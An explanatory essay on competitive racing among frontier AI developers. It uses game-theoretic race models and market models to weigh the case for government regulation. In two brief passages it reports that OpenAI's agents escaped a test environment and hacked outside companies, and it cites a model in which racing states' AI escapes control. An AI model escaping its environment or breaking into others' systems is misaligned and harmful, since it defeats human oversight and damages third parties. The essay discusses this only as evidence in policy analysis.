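# Government regulation of AI companies as a remedy for competitive racing

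## The argument and the game behind it

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors. Critics of this competition, including some of the companies' own employees, worry about racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less safety work, because a rival might get there first. Many of these critics want governments to impose a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at the same time.

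Nobody has to be reckless for the argument to work. It concerns careful people who fear that their rivals will be less careful. In outline it runs:

1. Being first pays.
2. Safety work costs time.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people outside the company that built it.
4. No company can bind its rivals to slow down with it.
5. Therefore an authority over all of them must set the rules.

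### Who has made the case

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has made most of these points to journalists at different times. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he doubted companies would choose to set aside a third of their computing power for safety, but thought they might not object "if all of them had to do it". Late that year he told BBC Radio 4 that only government regulation could force large companies to do more safety research, as Common Dreams reported in *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*. He said in the same interview that the profit motive would not be enough, according to Brewminate. A year later he complained to Fortune that the industry is more concerned with short-term profits than with where the technology is heading, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies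 aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress that September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, as Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

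### What the premises rest on

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in profit or market share from being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find several sources of it in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Switching is inconvenient for customers whose AI agent has learned their habits. A lab with a strong internal model can also use it to help develop the next one. That help is already large. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

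In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the argument more fully than anyone quoted so far, and they acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some economists think late movers do better more often than not. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to race. But even in a race with no finishing line, companies that only want to stay ahead of each other have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

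It is easier to accept that safety work takes time. Testing a system and studying its social effects take staff and money that could have gone into faster development, and the results sometimes give the company a reason to delay or drop the product. Askell and colleagues accept the usual reply that safe products sell better, but only where buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Buyers of a large neural network mostly can't, and its makers often can't either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commerce drives a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards in response to one another, but he also describes pressure in the opposite direction. Recruits who chose Anthropic for some safety practice told the companies they had turned down, and those companies became interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience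 of hiring, so it is hard to know how strong this pressure is.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore doesn't take into account. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt the customers in the car and also pedestrians who had bought nothing from the company. Courts can make a company pay for some of this harm, but only up to what the company and its insurers own. A company that could cause far more damage than that has little reason to worry about the excess.

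Companies could in principle sign a contract to bind one another, but in the United States it might be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat an agreement among AI labs to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from even plainly useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, which would be a much lighter intervention than telling companies how to test. Some steps need no agreement. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but left limits on the rate of progress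 to coordination between companies, with government support for the legally difficult parts.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the authority would do better than the companies left to themselves. Askell and colleagues, who favour cooperation between companies, doubt that it necessarily would. Regulators who can't measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, bad rules can increase the danger, and companies can move abroad. They find the drug industry encouraging, because firms there don't race to the bottom on safety even though speed to market is worth a great deal. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure together make drug companies pay for their failures.

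### Two firms and one prize

In a small example with invented numbers, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each can test fully or rush, cutting the tests short to get ahead.

If both firms test, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one rushes, there is a 20% risk of a disaster that ruins both firms. If no disaster occurs, the rushing firm wins 90% of the time, so it expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and its careful rival expects 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. If both rush, their chances are even, but the risk of disaster rises to 40%, so each expects 0.6 × 50 = 30. In the table, firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

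| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A rushes** | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 72 by rushing and 50 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 30 by rushing and 8 by testing. So A should rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm gains by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected.

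Trust does not help here, because even if A is certain that B will test, A still gains 22 by rushing, and B knows it. The gain from rushing is 22 in both columns (72 − 50 and 30 − 8), so any expected penalty above 22 for rushing makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that rush, the fine has to be above 44.

A fine that comes after a disaster adds nothing, because the disaster has already ruined the firm. This is a reason to prefer checks before release to lawsuits afterwards. Hinton has drawn the same lesson from thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. According to the Tom's Guide article *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he wants companies to show an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it.

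Both firms should welcome the penalty, since it raises each firm's payoff from 30 to 50. This is Hinton's point about companies not objecting to a burden they all share. If a rule covers only one firm, the firm that obeys gets 8 and its rival gets 72. The public still gains, because the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 20%, but the firm under the rule will fight it or leave.

A firm in this position would ask for a common rule and keep rushing until it got one. That is roughly what happened in September 2026. TechRadar pointed out in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the companies calling for slower development named a model it would delay. But a firm that never meant to slow down would behave the same way. Hinton suspects there is some of this. He told NDTV in *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that companies say they want regulation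 but mostly oppose specific proposals.

The result depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. Suppose a company that rushed alone won only 60% of the time, with the risks as before. Its expected payoff would be 48, and its careful rival's would be 32. Testing would then be the better choice whether the rival tested (50 to 48) or rushed (32 to 30), so there would be no race for the penalty to prevent. Doubts about the first-mover advantage therefore apply to the whole argument.

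### When restraint can hold

Now suppose the 90% is restored and rushing is more dangerous, with a 50% risk of disaster if one side rushes and 60% if both do. A lone rusher then expects 45 and its rival 5. If both rush, each expects 20.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 5, 45 |
| **A rushes** | 45, 5 | 20, 20 |

A now does better by testing if B tests (50 against 45), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (20 against 5). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both rush. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

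If A thinks B will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 50*q* + 5(1 − *q*) to A and rushing is worth 45*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Testing is worth more only when *q* is above 75%. A firm that is only 70% sure its rival will test therefore rushes, even though both firms would prefer that both test.

An AI company that says it cannot slow down alone could be in an assurance game or in what Axios, describing the labs' position in 2026, called "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The two games call for quite different amounts of government intervention. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to keep punishing rushing because the temptation never goes away. In the assurance game, it may be enough to let each firm see what the other is doing. Outside evaluators who report whether a company really tests could lift *q* above 75% without anyone paying a fine. A small penalty also helps. With a penalty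 of 10, a firm needs only 25% confidence that its rival will test, and with a penalty above 15, testing is the better choice even against a rival that rushes.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem loosely enough to include both games. An older definition required that each party gain by defecting regardless of what the others do, while theirs requires only that each gain by defecting "given what we expect others will do". The factors they list as helping companies cooperate can be read off the tables: trust between developers (*q*), a high shared payoff from restraint (the 50s), little to lose if the rival cheats (the 8 or the 5), little to gain by cheating (the 72 or the 45), and a heavy shared loss if everyone cheats (the 30s or the 20s).

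Choi and colleagues find both situations in a model where two firms decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. The race to the bottom is sometimes the only equilibrium and sometimes one of several. They call the second case "FOMO-driven", from "fear of missing out", and are more concerned about it than the arithmetic above might suggest. Fear of missing out makes races much more common in their model, and they think it strengthens the case for direct rules on release because policymakers have few ways to influence it.

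The game the companies are in depends on how much danger they think their own haste poses to them. If the prize is worth 100 and a company that rushes alone has a 90% chance of winning it, restraint is a best reply to restraint only when that company puts the risk of disaster from rushing above 44%. In late 2024, Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades, and a firm that put the risk of its own rush at that level would still rush. Accidents can change such beliefs. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A single pause is weak evidence that a firm would hold back for long.

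### The people outside the game

Both tables show payoffs only for the two firms. Suppose outsiders would lose 1,000 in a disaster in the first game. When both firms rush, their combined payoff is 40 lower than with full testing, and outsiders lose 400 on average.

A binding agreement between the firms would stop the race, but it could still leave the risk too high. In both tables their joint payoff is highest when both test, so that is what they would agree on. The tables, however, give each firm only two choices. Suppose both can also shorten the tests a little, so that the product comes out sooner, the prize grows to 110, and the risk of disaster is 5%. Their joint expected payoff is then 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, which beats 100, so they agree on the shorter tests. If a disaster costs outsiders more than 90, the expected harm to them is bigger than the firms' gain of 4.5. At a cost of 1,000,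 it is 50.

Agreements between competitors deserve some suspicion. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the firms in it, and that customers are better off when the firms fail to solve it. A safety pact can serve the public, but the firms will set the level of safety to suit themselves unless someone else has a say.

Outsiders also gain from AI, and those gains belong in the sum. Choi and colleagues work out when a single firm, with no rival at all, would release at the right time for society. The condition is

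uncompensated harm to others ÷ the firm's own liability = benefit to users ÷ the firm's profit.

When the two ratios are equal, society's gains and losses are the same multiple of the firm's own, so the firm's best choice is also society's. If users gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm chooses well when others bear $3 of uncompensated harm for every $1 it has to pay, but releases too early when they bear $10.

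Legislators can change the left-hand ratio through liability law, as far as the firm's assets allow. Even when the ratios are equal, two competing firms may release too early, because this kind of liability corrects their joint incentives but not each firm's incentive to release before the other. Choi and colleagues suggest addressing this by weakening first-mover advantages or, where governments can't do that, by direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act. Their condition can also fail in the opposite direction. When users stand to gain a great deal and the uncompensated harm is small, a firm without rivals would release too late, and a rule that delayed it further would make things worse.

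## Race models: when cutting safety is every firm's best reply

The tables above gave each firm two choices, full tests or a rushed launch. Real companies can cut testing a little or a lot, and a company that sees its rival cut a little may cut slightly more. Researchers have built several models to find out where this stops. In these models, the answer depends on how many firms compete, what they know about each other and who suffers when something goes wrong. Governments have some influence over all three.

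### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a race model that later modellers have extended and disputed. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

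A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Between companies, *e* measures how much the losers miss out on, with or without ill will, so it plays the same role as first-mover advantage in the last section.

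The number *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is small next to the usual gap in capability between two teams when *μ* is 10, but more than the largest possible gap when *μ* is 0.5.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams then all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

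- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win gives it *s* where a rival's win would have given it (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. The expected gain is *εes*/*μ*.
- With probability 1/*n* it was going to win anyway, and its AI is now less safe by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

Cutting pays for as long as *es*/*μ* is greater than 1/*n*. It stops paying at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

which is the Nash equilibrium when *μ* is below *en*. When *μ* is higher than that, all the teams take full precautions.

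With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Five teams settle at 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Adding teams lowers each one's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same.

Each of the five teams expects a payoff of 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06. If all five took full precautions, each would expect 0.2, so a common rule requiring full precautions would more than triple every team's expected payoff. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 would also help, cutting the risk to 40% with five teams and to zero with two.

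### What firms know about each other

Companies do know something about their own strength. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones can't. Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, a team's safety level is half its capability, and the winner's capability is 1 on average, so the risk of disaster is 50%. For any *μ* below *en* − *e* + 1, the general formula is

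risk = 1 − *nμ* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Take *e* = 1 and a leader who is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by setting its own just below 0.2. That would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.2, and losing would give it nothing. So the leader cuts to 0.3. To beat that, the second team would have to give up all its precautions, and then its victory would be worthless. The leader wins with an AI that has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. In general the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to 1, and averaging over all possible gaps gives

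risk = 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ],

where the last term applies only if *μ* is above *e*.

The table gives the risk of disaster for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5.

| Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes such a race more dangerous. That is a problem for governments that want AI companies to disclose more, though most of the increase in the table comes from teams learning about themselves, which no government could prevent. Learning about rivals adds two percentage points with two teams and almost nothing with five. The effect is larger when capability matters more. At *μ* = 3, two teams run a 15% risk if they know only their own capability and a 30% risk if they know both. When enmity is low, learning about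 rivals can lower the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1.5, the two-team risk is 33% with private knowledge and 30% with public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this reversal but left it out of their summary.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dispute the finding more broadly. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies. Their main change is to let luck into the contest. A competitor whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

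1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. At *m* = 50 it gives 99%. Armstrong and colleagues' rule, under which the smallest lead always wins, corresponds to an infinite *m*.

Public knowledge then makes competitors stop trying so hard if they learn they are far apart, and cut more safety if they learn they are close. In an example with high enmity (0.9, with *μ* = 1.44), public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As *m* approaches zero, nobody cuts safety at all, because cutting it gains them so little. Competitors who don't know even their own capability never run a higher risk than those who do, whatever the value of *m*, so that part of the older result still holds.

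The cold war has examples of both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force could not check this and thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. These cases are weak evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model and both are about speed and spending.

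The atomic bomb better illustrates the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the US government could forecast when it would have a weapon. It spent heavily, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. AI developers who release successive versions of a model therefore look more like the bomb-makers in 1942 than in 1939.

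All of this concerns information about capability. The evaluators who could help in an assurance game would report on companies' conduct, and a government could let them do that without publishing how capable a company's unreleased AI systems are. Nothing in either model counts against this kind of reporting.

### Is the cliff to blame?

The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the cuts in safety to a different feature of the model, a sudden jump in the payoffs. If two teams have equal scores, either can go from an even chance to certain victory by cutting its safety by a millionth. The expected gain is half the prize and the added risk is tiny, so each team keeps cutting. Real competition usually has no such jump, because a slightly less capable company might get lucky.

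Without the cliff, a company should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of making its AI safe and a 50% chance of winning. Moving some staff from safety work to development would change these to 76% and 55%. The chance of safety would fall by 5% of its value and the chance of winning would rise by 10% of its value, so the left-hand side is 5/10, or 0.5. If the rival is equally careful, and a safe AI from the rival is worth 70% as much to the company as its own, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the company should not move the staff. If a rival's success is worth nothing to the company, the right-hand side is 1 and it should move them.

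The company should also move them if the rival is only half as careful, because the right-hand side is then 0.65. Smoothing the payoffs therefore doesn't help a careful company that fears a careless rival. The company has less reason to hurry than before if the rival is more careful.

The cliff explains only part of the risk. When teams don't know their capabilities, the cliff disappears, because cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning only slightly. Yet five teams still run a 70% risk. A commenter on the post also doubted that the final prize was the main problem. More capable AI brings in more money and power at every step, so companies would have a reason to favour capability over safety even without a final prize.

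Another simplification in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, makes the race look safer than it should. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the risk goes up, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care and can rely on the other's, as countries do when they leave each other to cut pollution. If both sides' precautions count equally, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula raises the risk for two uninformed teams from 25% to 62.5%. Commercial AI resembles this version more closely, because a company whose model comes second still sells it.

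### Disasters that are worse than losing

At *e* = 1, a team in the original model considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is implausible if the disaster might kill the team. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a disaster be worse than losing. In its model, two states choose whether to race or pause, luck partly determines who wins, and an AI built by a racing state has a 15% chance of escaping control. The harm from an escape, *C*, is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

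For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these results when luck plays a small part:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When luck plays a larger part, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

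Racing is therefore the best reply only for players who don't fear the disaster enough, and companies may well be such players. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so for them a disaster is not much worse than coming second. A company would have a *C* of 1.6 only if its executives and staff feared for their own lives or other people's.

Fear of a disaster may not stop firms from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster that hits every player equally has no effect on the decision to launch. Suppose a rival is about to launch, the risk of disaster is 20% whoever goes first, and the winner of a safe race gets 100. Launching first is worth 80 minus a fifth of the loss from a disaster. Waiting gains nothing and carries the same expected loss, so launching is better by 80 however bad the disaster is. If the loss is 1,000,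 launching is worth −120 and waiting −200, so a rational player launches, although both players would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the suicide region, and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

The two papers disagree about whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, since a pausing state that wins anyway builds a safe AI, and two pausing states run no risk. In Tan's it doesn't, because the rival will launch something just as dangerous. Tan attributes the more hopeful result of an earlier RAND Corporation model to timing, since its players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. A company that expects a competitor to release an equally risky model next month is in the position Tan models. It could dread the outcome and still release first. More warnings about the danger would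 not change its calculation, but a rule that held back both companies would.

### Three zones

In all these models, a disaster harms every racer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that it harms only the firm that caused it, and reaches a much more cautious view of regulation.

They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating a best reply. Pairs of firms from a large population race each other. A safe firm needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe firm skips the cost of safety and works *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed), but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Firms earn a little income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*, which they share if they finish together. Each firm is either always safe, always unsafe, or safe in the first round and then copies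 its opponent's previous move.

When the prize is near and dwarfs the income along the way, only *s* and *p* matter. Two safe firms earn *B*/2*W* each per round. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* each. The safe pair does better if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Firms may not choose what is better for the pair. When an unsafe firm meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* per round, while the safe firm gets none of it. Suppose half the population is safe. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, a safe firm earns *B*/4*W* and an unsafe one 3(1 − *p*)*sB*/4*W*. Safety is then the more successful habit, and the likelier one to spread, only if

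*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The firms that copy their opponents don't alter this. By the time they react, they have lost the lead.

If cutting safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Setback risk *p* | Better for the racers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

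Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone firms are careful without regulation, and in the innovation zone it would stop them from doing something worthwhile. With five firms in each race, the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because it takes only one unsafe firm to win. Experimenters have since put people and AI agents into races based on this model.

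If the prize is so far off that firms care mainly about their income in each round, firms that copy their opponents do well and caution spreads by itself, sometimes more than is good for the racers. With an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and nobody checking, safety can spread once *p* is above 25%, but the racers would earn more if they all cut corners until *p* reaches 50%. Han and colleagues think a government should encourage risk-taking between those two values.

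Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that the dilemma zone also shrinks when a few firms have far more connections than the rest. Limiting each firm to four neighbours on a grid made hardly any difference. These results are probably more relevant to the wider AI industry than to the frontier developers, who are few and all compete with one another.

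The upper limit of 0.78 depends on firms copying each other across a large population. If there are only two firms and both are already unsafe, then with *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.9 neither wants to become safe alone, because it would lose the whole prize to the other. With Han and colleagues' payoffs, the two-firm game is a prisoner's dilemma for *p* between 0.33 and 0.67 and an assurance game above that. A handful of companies could therefore stay stuck in a race well inside the compliance zone, and a rule, or even a believable promise, could get them out.

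### Who bears the harm

The lower limit matters more for policy because it implies that regulating a race with a 30% chance of disaster would make things worse. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview by the same research group, repeats the warning that punishing all unsafe development would hold back beneficial innovation in this zone.

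But "social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the racers, which leaves out customers, bystanders and everyone else. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the safe firm in the race, but they did not add anyone outside the race. The thresholds for a near prize stayed the same, which is unsurprising, since a safe firm that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose.

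Suppose an unsafe race ends in disaster with probability *p*, and a disaster costs outsiders nine times the prize. For every 1 that two safe firms produce, two unsafe firms now produce *s*(1 − *p* − 9*p*). Cutting corners is better for society only if

*p* < (1 − 1/*s*)/10,

which is 3.3% at *s* = 1.5. The firms don't pay the outsiders' losses, so they behave as before, and the zone in which regulation helps now runs from 3.3% to 78%. Outsiders gain from successful AI as well. If a success is worth twice the prize to them, the lower limit goes back up to 8.3%, still a long way below 33%.

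The group defends its assumption in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which describes the risk in races to lead a particular field of AI as "more directed towards individual developers or users than collective ones". But developers and users should be treated separately, because a user's loss costs the developer money only through lawsuits or lost sales. The assumption suits a product whose failure mainly embarrasses its maker, but not AI agents that break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did.

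The innovation zone also depends on how the model accounts for time. The model measures earnings per round, so a prize counts for about 50% more if it arrives after 67 rounds instead of 100. That makes sense if firms can immediately start another similar race. If there is only one prize to win, finishing early is worth much less, and two firms that cut corners would mostly be risking the prize to get it a little sooner.

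## Market models: more competitors and earlier release

Economists usually expect customers to benefit when more firms enter a market. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, five teams ran a much higher risk of disaster than two. That model left out budgets and customers, so it is a poor guide to a real market. Two economic models from 2026 add some of what was missing. One is about how firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and the other is about when they release a product that may be unsafe.

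### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources, such as computing power, between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whoever caused it. They find that when more firms share the same pool of resources, a larger part of it goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

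An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the probability that a firm's AGI is safe equals the share of its budget it spends on safety, and the firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed. The winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 if it isn't.

Now let one firm spend 1% more on speed. It can take extra chances of winning only from its rivals. With one equal rival, its own chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, or by 0.5% of its value. With four equal rivals there is more to take, and its chance rises from 20% to about 20.16%, or by 0.8% of its value. The cost is that its AGI is a little less safe if it wins. Relative to its chance of winning, that cost is the same in both cases, so the firm with four rivals moves more money into speed. With *n* firms, each stops where

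safety spending ÷ speed spending = 2*n*/(*n* − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on safety | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | −24 |

### Racing for a loss

With more than three firms, every firm in the example expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but none wants to leave the race. If one of five firms dropped out, the other four would still run a 27% risk of catastrophe, so the expected payoff for the firm that left would be −27 instead of −14. Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's suicide region has a similar logic, which would also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology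 while investing billions in it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative the critical market size. In the example it is

2 + (value of winning ÷ a firm's loss in a disaster),

which comes to three. A market below the critical size is not necessarily safe. If a disaster cost each firm only 10, the critical size would be 12, and five firms would expect to profit from a race with a 42% risk of disaster.

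Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk in a market below the critical size and raises it in a market above. Impatience can produce this result. Suppose resources are so scarce that the wait for AGI halves the present value of whatever it brings, good or bad. In a market of two, firms look forward to AGI, so they skimp on safety to get it sooner, and the risk is 23%. With plentiful resources, AGI comes soon anyway, and the risk falls to 20%. In a market of five, firms dread AGI, so scarcity gives them a reason to go slowly, and the risk is 26%. Plentiful resources remove that reason, and the risk rises to 29%. With three firms, the risk is 25% either way.

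A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with two or three developers. Dziuda suggested that governments limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

### Commitments and a public developer

A firm can sometimes gain by binding itself to be careful, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 90% of its budget on safety instead of 80%, its rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has more to lose from its own mistakes, so its best reply is to raise its safety spending to about 85%. The risk of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's is 38. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival has slowed down, the committed firm would do better by cutting its safety spending to 82%.

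*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a less hopeful account of how rivals respond. In its model the labs compete for a prize, and each also has a business that it keeps if it loses. When one of *n* evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times that business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business for the others to slow down, and with five, more than 15 times.

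Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, even though an extra competitor normally makes things worse. Switzerland is advancing a similar model, according to UChicago News. The benefit may depend on what the private firms get if the public developer wins. Suppose a public developer joins the two firms in the example with the same budget as each of them and spends 90% of it on safety. If the private firms gain nothing from its victory, they become slightly less careful, and the overall risk stays at about 20%. Adding a third private firm instead would raise the risk to 25%. If a public victory is worth half as much to each private firm as its own victory, the firms become more careful and the risk falls to 17%. A cautious public developer would therefore reduce risk more if it also shared its results widely.

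### Release now or test first

Choi and colleagues study the release date rather than budgets. Their model has two periods, and each firm has a product that may be unsafe. If a firm releases in the first period, everyone learns whether its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster, and the firm pays part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that waits can run a private beta test, which never flags a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one.

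In a simple example, a single firm has a product with a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period and a disaster costs the firm 100. If the firm releases at once, it learns from customers' use whether the product is safe, and it expects 45 − 55 = −10 in the first period and 45 in the second, or 35 in total. If it waits and its test catches 90% of unsafe products, it expects 45 − 5.5 = 39.5, so it waits. If the test catches only half of them, the firm expects 17.5 from waiting, so it releases at once.

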